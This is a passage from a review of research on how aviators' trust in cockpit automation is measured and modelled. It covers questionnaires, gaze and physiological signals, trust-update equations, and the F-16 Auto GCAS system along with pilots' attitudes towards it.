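Ranes and colleagues distinguished three kinds of behaviour. Delegation was switching the automation on unprompted, compliance was switching it on after a prompt that appeared when the aviator's performance dropped, and reliance was how long the automation stayed on. The aviators also filled in a six-item questionnaire about trust in technology before the trials and the Jian checklist after each one.

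Trust in technology in general predicted trust in this system. Each extra point on the general trust questionnaire went with 1.38 more points on the system trust questionnaire (p = .047, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in 21). Neither score significantly predicted how long the aviators left the automation on (all p > .48), and neither predicted delegation or compliance. Delegation depended much more on the task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but radio calls in only 25 and system monitoring in 24.

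Aviators were also more likely to comply with a prompt when they rated their workload higher. This fits Jeevanandam and Jain's assumption that busy people are more willing to leave work to the automation. A rise in compliance could therefore look like a rise in trust when the aviator has too much to do. Using the automation improved performance by about one point for every extra 10% of the time it was on, but did not make the aviators feel less busy. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring it.

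The study gives good reason not to predict use from a questionnaire alone, but it doesn't show that trust and use are unrelated, because a sample of 17 people can reliably reveal only a strong link. The aviators' use of the automation also did not change with its reliability, although performance is the best-supported influence on trust. They may not have noticed the difference between 70% and 90% reliability in five minutes, or may have found the automation useful at both levels. They also had little to lose at a desk, so they may have chosen mostly by convenience, whereas a pilot close to the ground has more reason to act on a doubt.

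### Gaze and the live dogfights

An eye tracker records where a pilot looks, often a hundred or more times a second. A single glance means little, so researchers usually work out how the pilot divided attention over a longer period. They tend to assume that a pilot who doubts the automation checks it more.

In trials for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which developed AI agents for dogfighting, the pilot managed a battle while the agent handled the manoeuvring. According to *Automating Flight Control*, DARPA hoped to tell how much pilots were checking on the agent from how often they looked out of the window instead of at the battle management task.

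Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tried such measures in real flight. Nine evaluation pilots took part in an experiment with nine combat scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a close-range dogfight, while the pilot monitored the agent and worked as mission manager. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and performance on the mission task.

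Highland and colleagues derived three potential indicators of trust: disengagement of the agent, a "cross-check ratio" for how much the pilot checked on it, and workload. They used conventional trust ratings to validate the indicators and concluded that such indicators can be measured objectively and in real time in a live dogfight. They left it to later work to determine whether a pilot's trust was appropriate, too high or too low.

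The great advantage of this experiment over a desktop task is that the pilots were in the air and had something at stake. But it included only nine pilots, and the three indicators overlap. Checking the agent takes work, so a pilot who checks more may also show a higher workload. Workload can also rise because the opponent is better or the mission task is harder.

It is also unclear whether the pilots were trusting only the agent. In the trials that *Automating Flight Control* describes, the agent generated commands and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out. If Highland and colleagues used the same arrangement, a pilot who seldom looked up may have been trusting the safety pilot as much as the agent.

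A later live-flight experiment shows why workload is a poor measure of trust. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, found that when a system helped pilots divide their attention, their trust and task performance rose and their workload fell. The workload reading alone could not have shown whether the pilots trusted the agent more or just found the job easier.

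Gaze can also be hard to interpret. A bored pilot may stop checking the automation and so appear to trust it. A frightened pilot may stare at the ground whatever the software is doing, and a safety pilot on final approach watches the runway because that is the job. Gaze is most informative about trust when the pilot has something else worth looking at and has not been told to watch the automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues gave 24 Army aviators several jobs at once and measured how much they kept monitoring a job after the automation had taken it over. They analysed this together with a trust questionnaire and the aviators' reliance on the automation.

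Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, tried to estimate trust automatically from gaze, using recordings of 22 people from the drone study. They mapped where each person looked in the 30 seconds before a trust rating and trained models to classify the rating as low or high for that person. Gaze was more scattered before low ratings. The best model was right 76% of the time.

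The model's other scores show that it had learned almost nothing. It caught all the low ratings (a recall of 1.00), and 76% of its "low" answers were correct (a precision of .76). Because its precision equaled its accuracy and its recall was perfect, it identified no high ratings correctly, give or take rounding. A program that always answered "low" would have scored the same, because about 76% of the ratings were low. Gibbs and colleagues also found that a model trained across participants performed poorly, so even a better version would need calibration for each pilot.

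### Heart and brain signals

Physiological sensors record signals such as heart rate, sweating and the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). They can take hundreds of readings a second without interrupting the pilot. To turn the readings into a trust estimate, researchers usually collect trust ratings at the same time and train a statistical model to predict the ratings from the signals. They can check the model only at the moments when someone gave a rating, no matter how often the sensors take readings.

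Many of these signals respond to arousal, so they can reflect fear, effort or excitement as well as doubt. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their trust analysis because they considered them closer to measures of stress. In the F-16 simulator, Scielzo and Lin compared pilots' heart rates within 30 seconds of a report on a target with their heart rates at other times. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. It also may not reflect trust in the system, since a pilot who learns that the last target was a decoy may be annoyed with the system, themselves or both. Scielzo and Lin lost much of the data because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless sensor, which could also happen in a cockpit.

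Two recent models predict trust ratings better, though the experiments behind them did not involve flying. In both, people worked at a computer with an autonomous system that searched satellite data for troop movements and sometimes made mistakes. They rated their trust on a slider from 0 to 1.

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, collected 2,304 trust ratings from 12 people, one every 45 seconds. Their model combined signals from the heart, lungs, skin, eyes and brain with mouse clicks and background surveys. It accounted for 64% of the variation in ratings on trials not used to fit it, with a typical error of 0.13. But some participants gave high or low ratings nearly all the time, so a model can do well partly by identifying the participant, and this one was not tested on new people. The possible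 inputs also included a second self-report, available only after each trial, in which participants used a slider to state how much they had relied on the system's recommendation.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, estimated trust from brain signals alone in 10 people, who rated their trust every 30 seconds. Their model reduces 372 EEG measurements to two numbers and tracks how these change over time. Its estimates correlated with the ratings at .60, compared with .36 for a model that treated each moment separately, so taking earlier moments into account helped. The typical error was 0.12. Qin and colleagues trained the model separately for each person and estimated trust at each moment using the recording of the whole trial, including what came afterwards. A cockpit system would have only the recording up to that moment,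 and they did not report how accurate the model would be with only that data.

These errors are large compared with the differences in trust that determine whether a pilot takes over. In the invented gusty landing, the pilot's trust was below the threshold by less than half the typical error of either model. Even if the models were as accurate in an aircraft as they were at a desk, they could not reliably predict that the pilot was about to press the switch.

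### Matching the measure to the question

In *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten years of work. Scientists judged the quality of the studies, and military pilots judged whether each measure would suit their work. The researchers recommended 28 measures, advised caution with 23 and rejected six, but called for more research on how well the measures perform in operation.

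| Question | Main measure | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the pilot expect of automation in general? | Questionnaire before the first flight | Past use of similar systems |
| Did the flight change the pilot's opinion of this aircraft? | The same questionnaire before and after | A log of how well the aircraft flew |
| When did trust change? | Repeated rating | Flight data and a separate rating of risk |
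| Will the pilot leave the automation on? | Past use in similar conditions | Workload and the reason for each takeover |
| How closely is the pilot watching the automation? | Gaze, with a competing task | A rating, to separate doubt from duty |
| Is trust too high or too low? | Rating of expected success | The success rates of the automation and the pilot |

Measuring trust alone is not enough to answer the last question. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a test by Okamura and Yamada that uses three probabilities: the chance that the automation will succeed at a task (P_auto), the chance that the pilot will succeed at it by hand (P_man), and the pilot's estimate of P_auto (P_trust).

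Overtrust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto

Undertrust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto

Suppose the automation succeeds at a manoeuvre 80% of the time and the pilot 90% of the time, but the pilot believes the automation succeeds 95% of the time. The pilot overtrusts the automation and will probably let it fly even though it is less capable. If the pilot's own success rate were 70%, the same belief would not count as overtrust under this test, because the automation would still be the better choice. Lee and See compare trust with the automation's capability alone, so by their standard the pilot overtrusts it in both cases. Both approaches require performance data. A trust rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't translate into a probability, so a researcher who wants to apply the test has to ask the pilot how often the automation will succeed.

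Even for the simpler questions, estimating trust requires at least two kinds of data, which should have different weaknesses. Two questionnaires after landing both depend on memory, and heart rate and sweating both respond to stress, so either pair could agree because of that shared weakness. A pilot's rating of trust and a record of the pilot's behaviour make a better pair. A separate rating of risk helps to distinguish a fall in trust from a rise in the level of trust the pilot needs before relying on the automation.

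## Equations for how trust changes with experience

Repeated ratings record how one pilot's trust changes. Researchers can also use an equation to predict the next rating from the last one and what the aircraft has just done. Guo and Yang required such an equation to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments. Trust depends strongly on what it was a moment earlier (continuity), a failure usually changes trust more than a success does (negativity bias), and trust settles as a person keeps working with the same machine (stabilisation). The equations below reproduce these regularities to different degrees, and their predictions differ greatly for a pilot who sees a bad landing after a hundred good ones.

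### Trust as a running average

Lee and Moray asked people to run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, using automatic control, manual control or a mixture. Each person completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) write in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* that a pump failed on a single trial on one day and on every trial on another. The operators received no explanation, so they could judge the plant only by its performance.

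Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give the numbers that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, and T(t−1) is trust on the previous trial. Each trial lasted about six minutes. P is the plant's performance, from 0 to 100. F is the size of the fault, coded from 0 for no fault to 4 for a pump that strays 35% from its setting. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

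Suppose the plant runs at 80% with no faults, so trust settles at 9.1. The pump then strays 30% from its setting on one trial (F = 3), while the plant's performance holds steady. Trust falls by 2.2 points, then recovers to 0.4 points below its old level on the next trial and 0.2 below on the one after. If the fault persists, trust falls by 2.2 points at first and then declines towards a level 3.1 points below the old one. This matches the data in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, where Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and lasting faults were spread over several trials.

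Trust persists from one trial to the next because 0.570 of the old rating carries over. Lee and Moray also tried adding earlier trials, but these did not improve the fit. Everything before the last trial therefore affects trust only through the last rating. The same fault lowers trust by 2.2 points whether the operator has seen five good trials or fifty.

The equation is also linear, so it can predict trust ratings above the top of the scale. For a faultless plant running at 100%, it predicts that trust would eventually reach 11.4 out of 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it applies only where researchers can define performance and faults as the experiment did. Performance in a juice plant is output divided by input, but a flight-test team would have to decide what counts as an "80%" landing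 before it could use the equation.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, so in later experiments with the plant, Lee combined each operator's trust, self-confidence and standing bias for or against automation. Together, these accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used three automatic controllers.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, built a model that produces trust, self-confidence and the switching between them. Decision field theory, which they extended, describes how a preference for one option builds up over time until it is strong enough to act on. Their main equations are:

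T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s) SC(n−1) + s B_M(n) + ε(n)

D(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

T is trust and SC is self-confidence at step n. B_A is what the operator believes the automation can do, and B_M is what the operator believes they can do by hand. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust and self-confidence move towards those beliefs, so a small s means a lot of inertia. The ε terms are random. D is the operator's preference for the automation. The operator switches to manual control when D falls below −m and back to the automation when D rises above m, where m is a fixed margin.

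This example uses Gao and Lee's values, s = 0.5 and m = 0.27. Suppose a pilot's trust starts at 0.90, their self-confidence stays at 0.60, and they can see exactly how capable the automation is. A fault then cuts that capability from 0.90 to 0.10. Without the random terms, trust falls to 0.50 and then to 0.30. The pilot takes over at the second step, when trust is 0.30 below self-confidence. After the fault clears, trust rises to 0.60, 0.75, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.88. The pilot switches the automation back on only at the fifth of these steps.

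The delay comes partly from the margin. At a trust level of 0.75, this pilot leaves the automation as it is, whether on or off. Two pilots with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore behave differently if one of them took over a few minutes ago.

Recovery also depends on what the pilot can see after taking over. Gao and Lee update the belief about the automation in one of two ways:

B_A(n) = B_A(n−1) + [C_A(n−1) − B_A(n−1)] / b₁, if the operator can observe the automation

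B_A(n) = B_A(n−1) + [B_start − B_A(n−1)] / b₀, if the operator cannot

C_A is the automation's actual capability, and B_start is the operator's belief about that capability before any experience. The parameter b₁ is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poor one, and b₀ sets how slowly the operator's belief returns to B_start while the operator is not observing the automation.

A controller can observe radar without acting on it, but a pilot cannot observe how an automatic landing function performs while it is switched off. In the example, with b₀ at 50 as in the published model, a pilot who started with a belief of 0.90 and then cannot observe the automation needs more than 160 steps to switch it back on. The pilot gets no evidence during those steps, so belief drifts back at the same rate whether or not engineers have repaired the fault. An aircraft could supply some of the missing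 evidence by displaying the path its software would have flown while the pilot flew by hand.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran another version of the juice plant. Half of the conditions added a sound that followed the state of the plant, and half added meaningless noise. The simulated operators reproduced 74% to 79% of the variation in how people divided their time between automatic and manual control. Real operators rarely mixed the two within a trial, and the margin reproduces that all-or-nothing pattern. Correlations between simulated trust and average reported trust ranged from .73 to .90.

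These figures make the model look better than it is, because Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fitted the same data. They acknowledge that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The equations for belief are still the most useful part for aviation, since they explain how a repaired system can stay switched off because nobody sees it working. A simple average of past performance cannot produce this effect.

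### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang replaced the running average with a count. They describe a person's trust after task i by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the curve's average:

T(i) = α(i) / [α(i) + β(i)]

After a success, α grows by w_s and β stays the same.

After a failure, β grows by w_f and α stays the same.

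Here w_s is the weight of a success and w_f is the weight of a failure. The starting values of α and β represent how much trust a person has before the first task and how firmly they hold it. A person who starts with α = 10 and β = 5 has the same trust as one who starts with α = 100 and β = 50, but each new success or failure changes the first person's trust much more.

This example applies the weights 20 and 50, from an illustration by Guo and Yang, to a hypothetical pilot's experience of automatic landings. The pilot starts with α at 100 and β at 50.

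| Experience | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first landing | 100 | 50 | 0.67 |
| After 10 good landings | 300 | 50 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| After 15 more good landings | 600 | 100 | 0.86 |
| *Or:* after 100 good landings | 2,100 | 50 | 0.977 |
| After one failure | 2,100 | 100 | 0.955 |
| After 105 more good landings | 4,200 | 100 | 0.977 |

A long good record makes the fall smaller and the full recovery longer. The reason is easy to see from the counts. A failure doubles β from 50 to 100, so α has to double as well before trust is back where it was. Doubling 300 takes 15 good landings, while doubling 2,100 takes 105. In general, the number of successes needed is:

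(w_f × α) / (w_s × β)

with α and β taken just before the failure. "Full recovery" is a misleading measure of harm here, since the pilot with the longer record never falls below 0.955 while making those 105 landings.

Negativity bias has two sources in this model. At the start, a failure lowers the pilot's trust from 0.67 to 0.50, while a success raises it by only 0.04. Part of the difference comes from the larger weight on failures. But even if both weights were 20, the first failure would lower trust by 0.08, twice what a success adds, because trust that is already high can fall further than it can rise. A larger change after a failure therefore does not prove that people give failures extra weight.

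Stabilisation follows from the growing totals, because each new landing is a smaller share of the record. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches:

r w_s / [r w_s + (1 − r) w_f]

With weights of 20 for successes and 50 for failures, trust settles at 0.48 when reliability is 70%, 0.78 at 90% and 0.998 at 99.9%. The starting values don't affect this long-run level, so two pilots with the same weights should reach the same trust even if their first impressions differ. Trust settles below the actual reliability whenever failures weigh more than successes. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because a trust rating is not a probability.

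### The drone experiment

The data came from an experiment by Yang and others in which each participant steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' pictures. Participants could open only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic detector reported danger and was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials. Each person did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. Guo and Yang used data from the 39 participants who received yes-or-no alerts.

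Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust ratings in turn, using the other 38 people's ratings to work out which starting values and weights were plausible. Their model also received the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a probabilistic model called Optimo. Guo and Yang had limited both of the other models to the machine's record of success and failure, so the comparison supports counting successes and failures as a way of using that record. It does not show that their model would still be more accurate if the others had all their usual inputs.

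The accuracy depends partly on how often people rate their trust. With a rating every second trial, the error fell to 0.059, and with one every 25 trials it rose to 0.085. Even the smaller error is more than twice the 0.022 that the invented pilot loses after a hundred good landings, so the experiment supports the general shape of the curves much better than any one small late drop.

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the machine's record and settled as the model predicted. The trust of "oscillators" kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers" gave low ratings throughout. Four people reported very low trust on almost every trial.

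These types are based on two measures, a person's average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's error in predicting it, and are not established personality types. A Bayesian decision maker is partly someone whose trust the model predicts well. An oscillator might have been responding sensibly to something the model leaves out, such as the difference between a missed threat and a false alarm. The types are still a reason not to apply an average curve to a particular pilot, since a disbeliever's trust would not rise even after a hundred good landings.

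### Separate rules for rises and falls

Another way to make failures count for more is to use one equation when the machine does well and a different one when it does badly. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, did this with what engineers call a switched linear model:

T(k+1) = A T(k) + B P(k) + G

T(k) is trust at step k, and P(k) is the machine's recent performance compared with its longer-run average. A is the share of trust that carries over from one step to the next, B is how strongly performance affects trust, and G is a constant that raises or lowers trust at each step. A, B and G take one set of values when P(k) is below zero and another otherwise. Extra rules keep T(k) between 0 and 100.

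Fifty-one people supervised a simulated group of robots that searched for 30 survivors, while also doing subtraction problems. They could spread the robots out to search faster or draw them together to detect survivors more reliably. They reported changes in trust in steps of 5 percentage points. Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

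People fell into three groups based on their two values of A. About 59% were "ambivalent", meaning their trust carried over at nearly the same rate after good and poor performance. Another 33% were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern. Even in the ambivalent group, B was 24.2 for poor performance and 8.9 for good performance, so a shortfall moved trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus.

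The pessimistic group's numbers are odd because B is negative in both sets (−2.7 and −4.8), so better performance pushes trust down and worse performance pushes it up. With the constant G included, at a trust level of 50, the fitted equation raises trust by 0.33 points per step when performance is just below its dividing line, but by only 0.13 when performance is just above it. This does not fit the description of people who are quick to lose trust and slow to gain it. More likely, the performance measure, which was based on the rate of finding survivors, missed what these people were judging. They may have cared about how the robots moved or how many suspected survivors remained unconfirmed.

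The tests on the second session also suggest that a person's response to experience isn't fixed. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the group's equation had a smaller maximum prediction error than equations fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions. If people change that much between two short games, one simulator session is a weak basis for predicting how a pilot will respond months later.

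Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues (2024), in *Human Autonomy Teaming*, propose that trust rises along one path and falls along another. They borrow the idea from hysteresis in magnets. Iron stays partly magnetised after a magnetic field is removed, so its state depends on its history as well as on the present field. They treat met and unmet expectations as the field and trust as the magnetisation.

The trust curve falls more steeply than it rises. Trust rises only to a level that suits the machine's ability, and the longer it stays there, the more unmet expectations it takes to shift it. Distrust also becomes harder to change the longer it lasts, so a machine can perform well for some time before its operator's trust begins to rise. The curve never returns to its starting point, because a person who has used the machine cannot go back to having no experience of it.

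Unrein and colleagues offer a diagram without an equation or data, but an experiment could still test their proposal. In the Beta model every failure lowers trust at least slightly, whereas under hysteresis a failure should sometimes not change well-established trust at all. Trust ratings that stayed flat over repeated failures and then dropped suddenly would favour hysteresis, if the rating scale were fine enough to rule out small changes.

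### What each model predicts about one late failure

Suppose a pilot has seen many good landings, then one failure, then good landings again.

| Model | Immediate fall in trust | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | The same as after a short record | Nearly complete within a few trials |
| Gao and Lee | A fixed share of the gap between trust and the new belief | Fast if the pilot can watch the automation, very slow if not |
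| Guo and Yang | Small, and smaller the longer the record | Long, if recovery means the exact old level |
| Williams and colleagues | Set by the performance shortfall and the person's group | Set by a separate rule for good performance |
| Unrein and colleagues | Small or none | May need none |

Unrein and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and others, which found that a robot's errors changed trust more at the very beginning than after a long period of use. Lee and Moray's equation cannot reproduce this, because in it a fault of a given size always lowers trust by the same amount.

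The Beta model has the opposite weakness, since it ignores order. The invented pilot's trust ends at 0.75 whether the bounced landing comes before or after the ten smooth ones. In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault ten trials ago has practically no effect, while one on the latest trial lowers trust by the full 2.2 points.

Dekarske and colleagues found signs that the order of experiences does affect trust. They had 80 people search a grid on a screen alongside software agents that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they had found. Among people whose agents varied in ability from trial to trial, a model that used the sequence of trials fitted trust better than one that treated each trial separately. The improvement in predicting the next rating was moderate, and they suggest that recent trials may count for more. Together with the result on early errors, this suggests a model in which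 a long record reduces the effect of a failure, but old landings gradually count for less. Multiplying α and β by a number slightly below 1 before each update would have this effect, though Guo and Yang did not test this.

The models disagree more about repeated failures. After the invented pilot's trust recovers to 0.86 from the first failure, a second failure lowers it to 0.80, about half the first drop. Raeth and Reising predicted the reverse when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation to a fighter pilot on a ground-attack mission. In their simulation of seven failures, an experienced pilot's trust fell to 45% after the first and 19% after the last, while an inexperienced pilot's fell to 42% and then 14%. Trust sank further because faults accumulated and the danger rose. Neither prediction is based on pilots' ratings.

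### Flight phase, severity and the threshold

None of the four families of model has a term for the phase of flight, so a missed turn in cruise and a sudden drop of the nose at 50 feet can have the same effect on trust. To address this, Raeth and Reising added a term for danger, calculated as the chance of a hazardous event multiplied by the chance that it would injure or kill. As danger rises, the maximum level to which trust can recover falls from 10 to as little as 5. Danger is highest over the target and low after takeoff.

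Raeth and Reising chose the form of this rule themselves, and no pilot flew the simulated mission. They updated trust every 12 seconds but used coefficients fitted to six-minute trials in the juice plant. If 57% of trust carries over at each step, only 6% of a disturbance remains after five steps, which took half an hour in the juice plant but would take a minute in the simulated mission. To keep the original speed, about 98% would have to carry over at each 12-second step. Raeth and Reising slowed the changes by replacing the previous values with averages over a longer period, but they had no data from which to set its length.

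Carry-over values describe the inertia of trust per time step, so they are not directly comparable between studies whose steps differ in length. Jeevanandam and Jain found values close to 1 for trust in their driving simulator, where each step lasted one second. Their drivers' trust was not necessarily more stable than the juice plant operators' trust, which kept 57% of its value over six minutes.

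Jeevanandam and Jain's equation does respond to the situation:

T(k+1) = a T(k) + b d(k) + c

Here a is the carry-over, b is the effect of a construction zone, c is a steady drift, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. On average b was negative, so trust fell in the zones. A flight version could set d to 1 during landing. But the equation has no term for what the automation does, because the automation in the study never made a mistake. In real landings, where difficulty and errors occur together, researchers would need a term for each and enough flights to separate their effects.

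The equations handle severity little better than flight phase. Lee and Moray's F measures how far a pump strays from its setting, but not the harm that could follow. A pump that is 30% off is not comparable to an airspeed that is 30% off. The Beta model treats all failures alike, a limitation that Guo and Yang acknowledge. Adding a weight for each kind of failure to the equations would be easy, but a test programme with four failures in a year would have too little data to estimate four weights.

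The equations also omit the trust threshold or treat it as constant. Gao and Lee keep their margin constant, although they describe a higher margin as suited to riskier decisions. The failure that lowers the hypothetical pilot's trust from 0.86 to 0.75 does not lead to a takeover in cruise if the threshold there is 0.40, but it does on a gusty approach with a threshold of 0.80. Even a perfect prediction of trust would not be enough to predict that takeover without a separate estimate of the threshold.

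### Why the numbers may not carry over to certified functions

The drone experiment gave each participant roughly 10 to 30 wrong alerts in an hour. By contrast, if an aircraft function fails once in a thousand uses, a pilot has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 500 uses. Ratings from a pilot who has seen no failures contain no information about w_f, the weight of a failure.

If w_f rose from 50 to 500, the long-run trust level at 90% reliability would drop from 0.78 to 0.26, and a researcher would notice at once. At 99.9% reliability, it would fall only from 0.998 to 0.976. Yet a single failure after a hundred good landings would take trust down to 0.79, compared with 0.955 when w_f is 50. Two pilots whose ratings look almost the same through years of normal service could therefore respond very differently to their first failure.

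Failures may carry more weight in an aircraft than in the drone task, where a wrong alert was routine and only slightly reduced the participant's performance. A failure of a certified function is a shock and may be dangerous. Successes may also carry less weight, because a pilot who fully expects the function to work learns little from watching it work again. Both changes would make trust fall further and take longer to recover than in the worked example. However, a pilot who begins with firm trust in certification has larger starting values, which would make the fall smaller. The drone data do not show which effect would be larger.

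Some functions rarely produce successes either. For an F-16 pilot who never experiences an Auto GCAS activation, α and β in the Beta model would stay at their starting values for a whole career. The equations covered so far have no term for what such a pilot hears from colleagues. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, model how trust spreads between team members. They also question the assumption that trust settles on long missions, because the studies behind it usually last hours or days. They argue that over longer periods, small early differences might lead people to end up with different levels of trust.

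Guo and Yang's long-run formula also assumes that the machine's reliability never changes. But an operator may install new software every few months, and a pilot then has to decide how much of the old record still applies. It seems reasonable to discard some old failures if the update fixes a known fault. But if the update replaces the landing software, a hundred good landings with the previous version may be weak evidence that the new one will land well.

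Researchers could estimate w_f directly by inserting failures in a simulator. But a pilot who meets a failure every few sessions soon comes to expect one, and is then no longer responding to a system that almost never fails. Giving each pilot one unexpected failure, late in a long series of normal flights, would avoid this problem but require many pilots, since each could provide only one observation.

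## How trust forms before and during service

The starting values in Guo and Yang's model represent the trust a pilot brings to the first flight with a system. That trust comes from the pilot's general attitude to automation, experience with older equipment, training and colleagues' stories. If the system rarely acts, the pilot may have little else to judge it by for years.

Pilots start forming habits with automation while they are learning to fly. Bender (2025) interviewed four instrument-flight instructors and seven trainee pilots at a university in the southeastern United States. The instructors knew the risk of over-reliance and emphasised flying by hand during instrument training. They also seemed aware that pilots' comfort with automation affects whether they use it. The young pilots tended to rely on automation but felt ready to fly by hand when a situation required it. This small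 set of self-reports shows how prepared the trainees felt but doesn't measure how well they would have flown.

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 220 commercial pilots' attitudes to AI in general, conducted between November 2024 and August 2025. Three-quarters of the pilots were airline captains or first officers.

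| Question | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you trust AI to assist with pilot tasks? | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Are you confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions? | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Are you confident that AI systems are safe and reliable? | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would you trust an AI agent to prevent a mistake without your intervention? | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would you trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human's? | 17% | 36% | 47% |

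Only about a third of the pilots surveyed by Miller and colleagues gave a positive answer when asked whether AI can make accurate and timely decisions, and about the same share did when asked whether it is safe and reliable. The paper reports 73% and 71%, but those totals include neutral answers. More pilots trusted AI to assist them than were confident in its accuracy, which makes sense if they expected to catch its mistakes. About 93% said it was important to be able to override AI and stay involved in its decisions.

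The pilots may have had quite different systems in mind. Miller and colleagues introduced the survey with ground proximity warnings as an example of simple AI, and 39% of the pilots did not report seeing a clear distinction between automation and AI. Each pilot also answered only once, so the survey cannot show how an individual pilot's trust changed over time.

Only a quarter of these pilots would trust an AI agent to prevent a mistake without their input. Many F-16 pilots already fly with a similar but simpler system, Auto GCAS, which follows fixed rules and takes control only to prevent a crash into the ground. Researchers have tracked pilots' opinions of it from test flights into routine service.

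### When Auto GCAS takes control

Crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. Engineers had tried to prevent these crashes with warnings, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to one, and pilots switched off systems that gave too many unnecessary warnings. Niedober, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* that a US defence analysis in 2005–06 found no change in the crash rate despite numerous ground warning systems.

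Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's navigation equipment to locate it on a digital terrain map. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the height of the ground ahead, leaving a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

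The main design problem was how long to wait before starting a recovery. In 1997, American and Swedish testers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Engineers concluded from these flights that a recovery would feel unnecessary if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. They called this interval the nuisance budget. Earlier work had used height above the ground, but the same height leaves much less time in a steep dive than in a shallow descent.

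The 1.5-second limit also means that a useful warning system will sometimes annoy pilots. An alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a warning that gives enough time exceeds the limit by at least half a second. Niedober and colleagues conclude that the designers had to automate the recovery to remove the pilot's reaction time.

The designers ranked avoiding collisions last of their three requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. This order makes sense even for a collision avoidance system, because pilots can switch it off. Suppose one version would prevent 96% of crashes when on, but activates so early that pilots switch it off on half their flights. A second version activates later and would prevent 90%, but pilots always leave it on. If the risk is the same on every flight, the first version prevents 48% of crashes and the second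 prevents 90%.

### What test pilots and engineers thought

Development of the system began in 1984 on a research F-16. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a US military presentation on the website of the Australian air-safety society ASASI, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots before the system entered service. Some decision-makers also believed that good pilots didn't crash and so wouldn't need it.

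Between 2012 and 2014, researchers led by Nhut Ho, an engineering professor in California, studied the people who had built and tested Auto GCAS. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, covers the pilots. It draws on questionnaires, interviews and field observations with 15 test pilots, who had all flown with the system and had worked on it for a median of 2.5 years.

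Pilots told the researchers that a good opinion of the development team had increased their trust before they flew with the system. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology when another pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did.

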